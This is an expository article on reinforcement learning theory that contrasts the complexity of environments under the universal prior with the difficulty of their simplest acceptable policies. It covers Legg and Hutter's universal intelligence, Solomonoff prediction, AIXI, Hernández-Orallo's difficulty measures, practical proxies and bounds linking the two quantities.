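# Complexity and Difficulty of Environments in Universal Priors for Reinforcement Learning

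## Environments, program length and the universal prior

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Its general theory needs a way to average an agent's performance over many possible worlds. The best-known choice is a universal prior, which weights every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. The length of a world's shortest program is its complexity. Its difficulty depends instead on how simple a good way of behaving in that world can be. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) separated the two and argued that a universal measure of intelligence must weight worlds by their complexity. José Hernández-Orallo later argued for organising the weighting by difficulty. They disagree about what the weights are for.

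### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that signals how good the agent's situation is. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy π maps a history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. Much of practical reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its world and that what comes next depends on the past only through the current state. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, explains that the general theory drops these assumptions and lets both the environment and the policy depend on the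 whole history.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. With biased coins another policy may do better, and an agent that doesn't initially know the bias has to infer it from the history. The goal is part of the environment because the environment produces the rewards, so giving the agent a different task requires specifying a different μ.

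Scoring a policy is less simple than adding up its rewards, because two policies can change places over time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that collects 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and collects 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but then every score depends on the factor that somebody picked. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected value of policy π in environment μ is then

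V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive cycles, and the average E runs over all the histories that π and μ can produce together. The coin game fits this format if round k pays 2^−k dollars. Always guessing 1 then has the value 1/2, and always guessing 0 has the value 1/4.

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argue that the cap on reward strictly speaking restricts the goal system, because a reward is an interpretation of the world's state and a universe contains no rewards as such. The cap seems to apply to the whole universe because they include the goal system in the environment for convenience.

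A second restriction, more important here, is that the environment must be computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Without this condition there would be uncountably many environments, most of them with no finite description and little structure for any agent to learn. A computable environment can still involve chance. A fair coin qualifies because a very short program computes its probabilities, even though no program computes a typical infinite sequence of its flips.

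### Program length as a measure of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

The reference machine U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. By convention, no valid program on U is the beginning of another valid program.

A program can print a string of a trillion zeros with a loop and a counter, and the number one trillion fits into 40 bits, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity K is tiny compared with its length. But if an irregular string such as 111010110000010… came from a trillion coin flips, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string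 in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The same measure applies to environments. Legg and Hutter list the computable environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and define an environment's complexity, K(μ), as the complexity of its position in that list. In effect, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment. It is low for the coin game and high for a world with thousands of unrelated rules.

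These lengths depend on the reference machine, but the dependence is bounded. If U′ is another universal machine, some program q makes it simulate U. When U′ runs q followed by the shortest program for x on U, it prints x. The complexity of x on U′ therefore exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem: for any two reference machines there is a constant c, the same for all strings, such that the two complexities of a string never differ by more than c. The theorem puts no general limit on the size of c, which matters when an argument depends on the weights.

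There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and some environments must get more weight than others. If a program is written by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior therefore gives each computable environment the weight 2^−K(μ). An environment with K(μ) = 10 gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with K(μ) = 20 about one millionth. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. Their sum can be less than 1, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, but this doesn't affect comparisons between environments.

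### Occam's razor and Solomonoff's predictor

The halving rule is a convenient way to make the sum finite. Legg and Hutter also give a deeper reason for it, Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Their example comes from intelligence tests. A test shows the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. Almost everyone sees the rule 2k, where k is the position in the series, and answers 10. But the polynomial

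2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48

also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four positions, and its fifth value is 58. The trick becomes visible after some rearranging. The polynomial equals 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), and the added term is zero at each of the first four positions and 48 at the fifth. Anyone can manufacture rivals like this without end, and the four given numbers cannot refute a single one of them. What favours 10 is that 2k is simpler. Test designers mark 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people already treat the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence.

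In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the razor into a method of prediction. The method combines it with a principle that goes back to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that is consistent with the evidence. Solomonoff's predictor never commits itself to the simplest hypothesis. It averages over all computable hypotheses ν about where the data come from:

M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the data x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Each new observation multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and a rescaling follows.

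In the number series, suppose the shortest program for the rule 2k takes 20 bits and the shortest program for the polynomial takes 50 (the figures are invented, but the program for 2k is shorter). Both rules give the observed numbers probability 1, so the data don't change the ratio of their weights, which stays at 2^30 to 1, or about a billion to one, in favour of 2k and its prediction of 10. If the fifth number turns out to be 58 instead, the weight of 2k drops to zero and the polynomial remains possible.

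The sum usually includes some hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. M is also commonly defined as the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips prints something that begins with x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives both definitions, which agree up to a constant factor.

How good is the predictor? Fourteen years after the original theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff supplied a first answer. Let μ be the true source of a sequence of bits, and at each step take the difference between the probability that M gives to the next bit being 1 and the true probability. Square these differences and add them up over the whole infinite sequence. The expected total, in the form that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms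 with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives, is at most

K(μ) · ln 2 / 2.

The bound follows from the definition of M and Pinsker's inequality. The true source μ is one of the hypotheses in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) μ(x) for any data x. The logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, regardless of the length of x. This logarithm is the total extra log loss from predicting with M instead of μ, and it is a sum with one term per step. Pinsker's inequality shows that the squared difference at each step is at most half the expected value of that step's term. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

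For a source of 100 bits, the bound is about 35. On average, the predictor is then off by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 predictions out of infinitely many. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states that if the source is deterministic, the number of outright errors is of the order of K(μ), the length of the source's shortest description in bits.

The proof of the bound uses only the fact that μ has some positive weight, so it does not establish Occam's razor. If μ had any other positive weight w, the same steps would give a bound of ½ · ln(1/w), which is also finite. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this to argue that the predictor is reliable because its average includes every computable hypothesis, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. That seems right about eventual success, but the weights still determine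 which sources have a small error bound, and under the universal prior those are the simple ones.

No computer can run the predictor that has this guarantee, and no computable predictor can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor gave no higher probability than the alternative. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it.

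### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter's agent AIXI, which goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, adds actions to Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes. AIXI averages over environments as Solomonoff's predictor averages over sources. This gives a mixture environment ξ, in which each computable environment μ has the weight 2^−K(μ), and AIXI is the policy with the highest expected value in ξ. At every step it updates the weights on the history so far, works out the expected total reward of each possible course of action, and takes the first action of the best one. It has no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an action that reduces uncertainty raises expected future reward whenever the information is useful, so maximising expected reward already accounts for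 the value of exploring. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is uncomputable, and it serves as a theoretical ideal.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence applies the same weights to any policy at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with total reward of at most 1. They call Υ(π) the universal intelligence of π. It is their formal version of the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ in spite of its strength at chess, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations scores higher, since it gains a little in a great many environments, including the simplest and heaviest ones.

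AIXI is the policy that maximizes expected value in the mixture ξ. A policy's expected value in ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, which is Υ(π), so AIXI has the highest possible Υ. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. Changing the weights changes the measure of intelligence and therefore which agent scores highest.

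The weight 2^−K(μ) depends only on the length of the environment's shortest description, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment that needs a very long program may still have a very short policy that earns high reward. This raises the question of whether an environment's weight should depend on the length of its own description or on the length of the simplest policy that does well in it.

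## What makes an environment difficult

Legg and Hutter give an example of an environment that is complex but not difficult. In it, what an agent observes depends on its actions in many intricate ways. Every program that computes this environment is long, so its complexity K(μ) is high, and an agent is unlikely to predict what it will see. But the reward is always the maximum, no matter what the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

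Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. A complex environment can therefore be easy, although the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's description of intelligence as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity might suggest otherwise. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify how good a solution must be, or whether to measure the complexity of the actions or of the policy that produces them. Hernández-Orallo worked through these questions in several papers between 2013 and 2015.

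### From optimal actions to acceptable policies

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) first considers defining difficulty in terms of actions. In a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps, some action sequences collect the maximum possible reward. The environment's difficulty could be the length of the shortest program that prints one of these sequences. Legg and Hutter's example is easy by this definition, because repeating a single action forever is optimal and a very short program prints that sequence.

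This definition fails when the right action depends on what the agent sees. Suppose an environment shows an incompressible string of bits, one at a time, and gives the best reward for repeating each bit. The optimal sequence of actions is the string itself, and the shortest program that prints it has about 1,000 bits for 1,000 steps and about 2,000 bits for 2,000 steps. Yet the policy "copy the last observation" solves the problem for any number of steps. If the bits come from coin flips instead of a fixed string, no sequence chosen in advance can reliably match them, but the copying policy still works.

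The next candidate for an environment's difficulty is the length of the shortest optimal policy, where a policy is a program that chooses actions. This program stays finite however long the episode lasts, and it describes a way of behaving. Two agents can perform the same 1,000 actions, one by copying what it sees and the other by reading from a stored list, but only the second needs a long program.

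A weakness of this version is that it requires an optimal policy. Hernández-Orallo plots the rewards of many policies in an imaginary environment against their complexity. The highest reward appears at complexity 30, so the definition gives a difficulty of 30, even though some policies of complexity 14 earn almost as much. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) adds that the highest attainable reward may be hard to calculate, and that one small mistake disqualifies an otherwise excellent policy.

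The remedy is to accept policies that are good enough. Choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and call a policy acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε. The difficulty of an environment is then the length in bits of its shortest acceptable policy:

D(μ) = min { length of π : V(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε }.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, and for the same reason, D depends on the reference machine only up to a constant.

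*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) considers a few ways to measure difficulty without the threshold. The expected score of a random agent is easy to define but gives only a baseline. An average over all policies, weighted by 2^−K(π), mostly reflects the scores of the shortest programs. A ratio of policy length to reward looks more promising, but in an illustrative case a policy of length 1 earns 0.42 and a policy of length 2 earns 0.78. The ratios are 2.38 and 2.56 bits per unit of reward, so minimising the ratio selects the lower-scoring policy. Using the ratio also assumes that twice the reward should require twice the bits, for which there is no obvious reason.

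### What the tolerance and the number of attempts change

An example in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) shows how much difficulty depends on ε. An agent sees two panels with up to 16 dots each and has to choose the one with fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more of them. A policy that always chooses the left panel is right half the time. Another policy, also without counting dots, tests random points in each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It scores 0.575 with one point per panel, 0.746 with 10, 0.8495 with 50 and 0.8675 with 100.

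At ε = 0.5, "always left" is acceptable and the task is nearly as easy as possible. At ε = 0.2, that policy fails, but one that uses 50 random points is acceptable. At ε = 0.05, none of these policies is acceptable, and the agent may need a longer program that recognises and counts the dots. Lowering ε can only remove policies from the acceptable set, so D stays the same or rises.

The difficulty of a given environment depends on the tolerance ε, and changing ε can reverse which of two environments is more difficult. Hernández-Orallo plays down the choice of ε, because rescaling an environment's scores has the same effect as moving the threshold, so one could use 0.5 for every environment. But rescaling the scores produces a different environment, so it doesn't settle how difficult the original is.

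Difficulty also depends on the number of attempts. In another of the tasks, the agent has to output a long text, which is the same every time, and sees the correct text afterwards. With a single attempt, an acceptable policy must already contain the text in compressed form. With many attempts and an averaged score, a short policy can fail once and then copy what it saw. With unlimited attempts, an even more general policy can try all possible programs in turn and keep the best one. The program for this search has a fixed length, which, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* acknowledges, is an upper bound on the difficulty of every task that has an acceptable policy and allows such a search.

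Legg and Hutter's framework has no resets, so an agent that spends its early steps searching may lose reward that it can never recover. How much it loses depends on the environment.

### Worlds where everything, nothing or chance succeeds

In an environment where every behaviour succeeds, the shortest program that produces any behaviour at all is acceptable, so D has its lowest possible value. Legg and Hutter's example is such an environment, no matter how long its own description is.

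A world where nothing succeeds has no acceptable policy to measure, so D is infinite by convention. Such a world can be simple, since a short program can give zero reward forever. Hernández-Orallo calls the tasks at the two ends of the scale "heaven" and "hell" tasks.

The coin game also has infinite difficulty, at least for small tolerances. Its best policy, always guessing one head, is very simple but has a value of only 1/2, so no policy is acceptable at ε = 0.2. Measuring the tolerance from the best attainable value instead of from 1 would make the coin game easy. It would also make a hopeless world easy, because every policy there attains the best value, zero. Neither convention gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but the threshold at 1 − ε distinguishes hopeless worlds from ones where high values are easy to attain, and it doesn't require knowing the best attainable value.

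Hernández-Orallo treats random agents as simple, and the environments they solve as easy, because the instruction to flip a coin for every action is short if policies have access to random bits. A definition based on action sequences could instead make random behaviour look extremely complex, since a typical sequence of coin flips is incompressible.

In one example, the agent chooses 100 actions, each 0 or 1. The environment then runs every program shorter than 90 bits for a fixed time and gives the full reward unless one of them has printed the agent's sequence. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can fail, so coin flipping almost always succeeds. A short program without random bits can also succeed by working out which sequences will be rejected and choosing another. It must run for longer than the environment's time limit, since otherwise its own sequence would be among those rejected.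 D does not include this running time because it measures only program length.

### Computing effort

The same gap appears in ordinary problems. A short program that searches every continuation of a chess game to the end would play perfectly, so chess has a low D whenever perfect play is good enough. No computer could finish the search. To count running time as well as length, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* adapts a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, known as Kt:

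Kt(μ) = min { length of π + log₂(steps π takes) },

where the minimum runs over acceptable policies and the steps are the expected number per attempt. Under this measure, 20 extra bits of program are worth having if they make the policy more than about a million times faster. For sudoku, the shortest acceptable policy is an exhaustive search, while the policy with the lowest Kt is an efficient solver. For addition, D favours a program that counts up one by one, and Kt favours a proper addition procedure.

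Taking the logarithm of time puts it on the same scale as program length, because a search through programs in order of length tries roughly 2^L of them before it reaches one of L bits. The resulting measure of effort is in units of the logarithm of computing steps. It also depends more on how efficiently a policy runs in a particular environment, whereas the policy's length is the same in every environment.

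If the environment involves chance, someone who has found a good policy still has to check that it is good. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) therefore adds to the difficulty the logarithm of the number of attempts that a reliable check requires. This number grows with the variance of the scores and with the inverse square of the margin by which the policy clears the threshold. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, checking with 95% confidence requires about 96 attempts for a margin of 0.1 and about 9,600 for a margin of 0.01. The check adds 6.6 to the difficulty in the first case and 13.2 in the second.

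All these versions concern the effort of solving an environment, but they can rank environments differently. D is closest to Legg and Hutter's remark about the simplest good solution. From here on, unqualified "difficulty" means D.

### Success rates and discriminating power

Psychologists who design tests usually mean something else by difficulty. They give a question to many people and see how many answer it correctly. Item response theory, the standard mathematical treatment, describes each question by a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer for a person of ability θ:

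p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the success rate from guessing, and b is the difficulty, meaning the ability at which the probability of success is halfway between c and 1. For example, if c = 0.1 and b = 3, a person of ability 3 has a 55% chance of success.

To estimate b, testers need people whose ability they already know, usually from earlier tests. Hernández-Orallo points out this circularity, which psychologists handle by refining tests and ability estimates in turn. The estimate also depends on the population tested. Many tasks that people find very hard are easy for machines, and vice versa, so the success rate among people may be a poor measure of a task's difficulty for other agents. D can be defined without a population, using only a language for policies. However, researchers can observe a success rate, and it reflects how readily real solvers find a solution,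 which the solution's length alone doesn't determine.

The remaining parameter, a, is the question's discriminating power, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger solvers. The curve's steepest slope is a(1 − c)/4. A question with a steep curve is very informative about people whose ability is near b, but reveals almost nothing about people far above or below it. Environments where every agent succeeds and environments where every agent fails are at opposite ends of the difficulty scale, but neither kind has any discriminating power, because all agents get the same score.

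Item response theory also works with populations of programs. In *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied it to the results of AI systems to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of Atari games and of the games in a general video-game competition.

### An experiment with cellular automata

In 2013 Hernández-Orallo tested several measures of difficulty in a small environment, a ring of 21 cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step a fixed rule updates each cell from its own content and that of its two neighbours. The experiment used four of the 256 possible rules, conventionally numbered 184, 110, 122 and 164. An agent sits on one cell and receives three bits about its immediate surroundings. It can stay or move one cell left or right, and it can keep, flip or overwrite the content of its cell. Its reward increases with the number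 of 1s nearby, and closer cells count more.

The policies were programs in a language with six instructions. Two instructions moved a pointer back and forth through the record of past observations. The other four added either 1 or the bit under the pointer to one of two counters, which determined the agent's movement and what it did to its cell. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions and added 100 agents that acted at random. Each policy ran for 300 steps. To estimate a policy's complexity, Hernández-Orallo simplified its program and compressed it with a standard algorithm, which gave values from 0 to 20.

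When every policy started in a fresh world, longer programs were hardly better on average. The rank correlation between complexity and reward was between 0.03 and 0.17 in the four worlds. The best reward among programs up to a given complexity can never fall as complexity rises, because allowing more programs cannot lower the best result. Its correlation with complexity, 0.70 to 0.94, therefore could not have been negative and is less informative than its size suggests. The complexity at which the best reward first appeared is more informative. It was 3 for rule 110, 6 for rules 184 and 122, and 11 for rule 164. The agents that acted at random all got similar rewards, close to the average program's in three of the four worlds, so their results showed little about the differences between policies.

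In a second series, the policies ran one after another in the same world, so each inherited the state its predecessors had left. Hernández-Orallo also repeated this series with 9,500 programs instead of 1,900. He measured difficulty both by the complexity of the simplest best policy and by a measure that allows a tolerance. For the second measure, policies are drawn at random with weights 2^−K(π). The difficulty is the binary logarithm of the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding a policy close enough to the best. A tolerance of 25% means a policy must get three quarters of the way from the average reward to the best one. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the smaller sample and the second from the larger one.

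| Rule | Best reward | Complexity of simplest best policy | Difficulty, no tolerance | Difficulty, 25% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 3 → 5 | 4.88 → 5.44 | 3.55 → 3.68 |
| 110 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 7 → 15 | 8.90 → 12.42 | 3.10 → 8.87 |
| 122 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 5 → 5 | 8.01 → 8.73 | 7.38 → 7.55 |
| 164 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 7 → 7 | 8.81 → 10.54 | 8.34 → 9.39 |

Rule 110 confirms that defining difficulty by the optimum is risky. The larger sample contained a slightly better but much more complex policy, which raised the complexity of the simplest best policy from 7 to 15. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the measure with a tolerance is more robust. That holds for the other three rules, but for rule 110 the larger sample raised the number of draws at 25% tolerance from about 9 to about 470. The tolerance is relative to the best policy found so far, so finding a better policy raises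 the threshold. A fixed threshold such as 1 − ε would not have changed, though a larger sample can still contain a shorter acceptable policy.

The experiment also compared difficulty with the complexity of the patterns that the rules produce when no agent interferes. Earlier work by Hector Zenil and colleagues ordered the patterns from simple to complex as 164, 184, 122, 110. The order of difficulty without tolerance was 184, 122, 164, 110. Rule 164 produces the simplest patterns, but good policies for it were rare. The experiment covered only four worlds and used a language that cannot express every policy, so it does not support a general conclusion. The difference between the two orders mainly illustrates how rewards and the agent's own influence can make a simple-looking world hard.

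### Later measures

Nobody can compute D in general, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Practical reinforcement learning needs numbers for neural networks on standard benchmarks, and researchers have proposed substitutes. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, fill a network with random weights θ many times, run each resulting policy without any training, and record its total reward R. Policy information capacity is the mutual information between weights and reward:

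I(R; θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high if different policies get different rewards and each policy gets about the same reward every time. A high value is supposed to indicate an easy task, because the agent then has control over its reward. A variant replaces the reward with a variable for whether the agent behaved optimally throughout the episode. On common control benchmarks, Furuta and colleagues found that these measures, and the variant in particular, matched the success of trained agents better than the alternatives did.

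Information capacity differs greatly from D in Legg and Hutter's example, where the reward is always the maximum. H(R) is zero, so the information capacity is also zero, which should mark the hardest tasks. The variant is zero too, because every episode is optimal. Both measures are also zero when the reward is always the minimum and the scale includes a higher reward that no policy can reach, provided that the variant's scale is fixed in advance. They seem closer to measuring discriminating power than difficulty.

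These measures also have trouble with less extreme tasks. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) applied them to simulated robot arms that have to reach a target. A two-joint arm is harder to control than a one-joint arm, and learning is harder with a reward only for reaching the target than with rewards for progress along the way. Yet with 10,000 random policies per task, policy information capacity rated the two-joint arm as easier, and its variant rated the tasks with rare rewards as easier. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the random weights cause these errors, because random guessing seldom finds a good policy when good policies are rare. They think a reliable measure has yet to be found.

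*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines policy complexity as the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much an agent's action depends on its state. In both of its test environments, trained policies with higher complexity earned more reward. Mutual information can differ greatly from program length. A policy that copies a random bit at every step has a trivial program, yet its mutual information is one bit per step, the maximum with two actions. The mutual information is zero for a policy that plays a long, irregular list of actions without observing the state, even though it needs a long program.

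The closest practical analogue of D is found in research on human-readable policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trains policies, converts them into small programs and compares program size with performance across environments. In some environments, policies much simpler than a deep neural network perform competitively, and the number of state dimensions helps predict which ones. If such a program is acceptable, its length in a fixed language gives an upper bound on D, up to the usual constant. A lower bound is much harder to obtain because it requires ruling out every shorter program.

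## How far complexity and difficulty can come apart

Legg and Hutter's world of constant maximum reward has a long description and a trivial solution. But if a computable environment has an acceptable policy, the shortest such policy can be longer than the environment's description by at most a fixed amount. This is because a policy can contain the description and compute from it what to do, which takes only a fixed amount of extra code.

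### The upper bound

Suppose that an environment μ is computable, offers finitely many actions and observations, and pays no reward after step t. If it has an acceptable policy, then

D(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c,

where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t, and c is the same for all environments and horizons.

The proof builds a policy from the shortest program for μ, the shortest program for t, and a fixed search program. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the search program can detect where each of the other two ends.

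To choose an action, the policy runs the program for t to find how many steps remain, then enumerates every way the episode could continue. For each possible history just before the last step, it uses μ to calculate the expected reward of every action and records the best one. One step earlier, it adds each action's expected immediate reward to the expected value of acting optimally afterwards. It continues backwards to the actual history and takes the action with the highest total. The calculation ends because the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite. No policy has a higher expected score in μ, so if any policy is acceptable, this one is. Its length is K(μ) + K(t) + c, where c is the length of the search program, so the shortest acceptable policy is no longer than this.

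In his 2013 paper on agent policies, Hernández-Orallo proved this bound for the shortest optimal policy in a deterministic environment (Proposition 2). The environment may contain other agents, whose programs then count towards its complexity. His Proposition 1 gives the same bound for the shortest optimal sequence of actions. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses a shorter version of the argument to defend a preference for simple policies. She argues that "find the optimal policy" is an instruction of fixed length, so the optimal policy for a hypothesis is at most a constant longer than the hypothesis.

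The horizon adds little to the bound, since encoding a million steps takes about 30 bits, even in a code that marks its own end. If the search program takes 500 bits (an invented figure), an environment of 200 bits with that horizon has a difficulty of at most about 730, and one of 20,000 bits has a difficulty of at most about 20,530. The constant c depends on the reference machine, and the bound is not very informative for environments much simpler than c bits.

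Chance complicates the proof slightly. A program may be able to calculate μ's probabilities only to any desired precision, and then it can't always tell which of two nearly equal actions is better. A fixed tolerance solves this problem and also removes the need for a horizon. Let the search go through t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and through every possible plan for t steps, while it estimates each plan's expected reward ever more precisely. It stops when it finds a plan that certainly collects more than 1 − ε. Rewards are never negative, so later steps cannot undo this. The result is

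D(μ) ≤ K(μ) + c′,

where c′ now includes a description of ε. This version requires that some policy score strictly more than 1 − ε, since otherwise the search never ends. The bound therefore doesn't cover worlds where nothing succeeds.

A solvable but difficult environment must therefore also be complex, so its weight under the universal prior, 2^−K(μ), is at most 2^c′ · 2^−D(μ).

### No lower bound

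Complexity can exceed difficulty by any amount. If any environment is changed to also display an irregular string of n bits, one per step, that has no effect on the rewards, its complexity rises by about n, because its program must also determine the string. Its difficulty rises by at most a constant, because the old policy still works if it ignores the extra bits. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) observe in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some coordinates of the state can likewise be arbitrarily hard for a neural network to express while the reward depends only on the others.

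At the other extreme, writing out a long text in a single attempt comes close to the upper bound, because it leaves no time to learn. With unlimited time, one might expect a short policy to learn whatever a long one has built in.

### Predictors that may learn forever

Sequence prediction is a good place to test this, because the agent's guesses don't affect what happens next. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how long a predictor must be when its learning time is unlimited. A predictor is a program that takes the first n bits of an infinite sequence ω and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict ω if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The complexity of ω, K(ω), is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Its predictor complexity, L(ω), is the length of the shortest predictor that learns to predict it, and serves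 here as the measure of difficulty.

The upper bound carries over:

L(ω) ≤ K(ω) + c.

A predictor can avoid all mistakes by counting the bits it has seen, running the generating program until the program has produced one more bit than that, and returning the last bit.

L(ω) can also be tiny when K(ω) is huge. An incompressible string of a billion bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a billion, but a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the string ends. Legg's other example repeats an incompressible block forever, so its later parts, unlike the zeros, stay about as complex as the block. A short program can still learn any such sequence by looking for the repetition.

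Time to learn does not always help, however. By Legg's Theorem 6.1, for every n there is a computable sequence ω with

n ≤ L(ω) ≤ K(ω) ≤ n + O(log n),

where each inequality holds up to a constant and the last term grows no faster than a multiple of log n. No predictor much shorter than n bits ever learns such a sequence, although a program of little more than n bits generates it.

The proof constructs a predictor that combines all predictors shorter than n bits. A program counts as a predictor if it returns a guess for every input. No general method can identify these programs, because a program that is still running might never finish, but a number of about n bits can record how many there are. After k bits of the sequence, the combined predictor runs all programs shorter than n bits on all inputs of up to k bits, until the recorded number of programs have returned a guess for every one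 of these inputs. For large enough k, these programs are exactly the predictors shorter than n bits. The combined predictor then copies the guess of the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far.

Let ω be the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the pooling predictor's guess. At each step, the short predictor with the fewest mistakes so far makes another one. Suppose some short predictor made only 50 mistakes in total. Then the predictor making the new mistake would always have at most 50 beforehand. This can't continue forever, because there are finitely many short predictors and each would pass 50 after at most 51 such mistakes. So every short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes on ω. The program that generates ω is only a constant longer than the pooling predictor, whose length is little more than the n bits of the recorded number.

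Legg proves in Lemma 6.2 that L(ω) is at most a constant if some program generates ω and, from some point on, always produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. The constant is the same for all such sequences because one predictor learns them all. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those whose output is too short or doesn't match the observed bits, and follows the first remaining program in a fixed order. The data eventually rule out every program that comes before the fast program for ω in this order and generates a different sequence. If an earlier program also generates ω, its predictions are correct.

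Any program that generates a sequence with a high L(ω) therefore takes at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely many n. At n = 100, a computer running a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. Legg notes that an even faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), would work equally well in the lemma. Long programs can learn some sequences that short ones can't, but no one could compute those sequences in practice.

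### The cap that a general learner sets

Legg's lemma has a consequence for policies that Legg does not draw. Each sequence can be turned into an environment in which the agent's action is its guess of the next bit, the next observation is the correct bit, and the score is the long-run proportion of correct guesses. The predictor from the lemma scores 1 in every such environment whose sequence is fast enough to compute. The difficulty of each of these environments is therefore at most the length of that predictor, however complex the environment is.

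A learner's length is an upper bound on the difficulty of every environment in which it eventually does well. This holds for any learner, including the search through all programs when attempts are unlimited. Under this scoring, D measures only what an agent cannot learn from experience.

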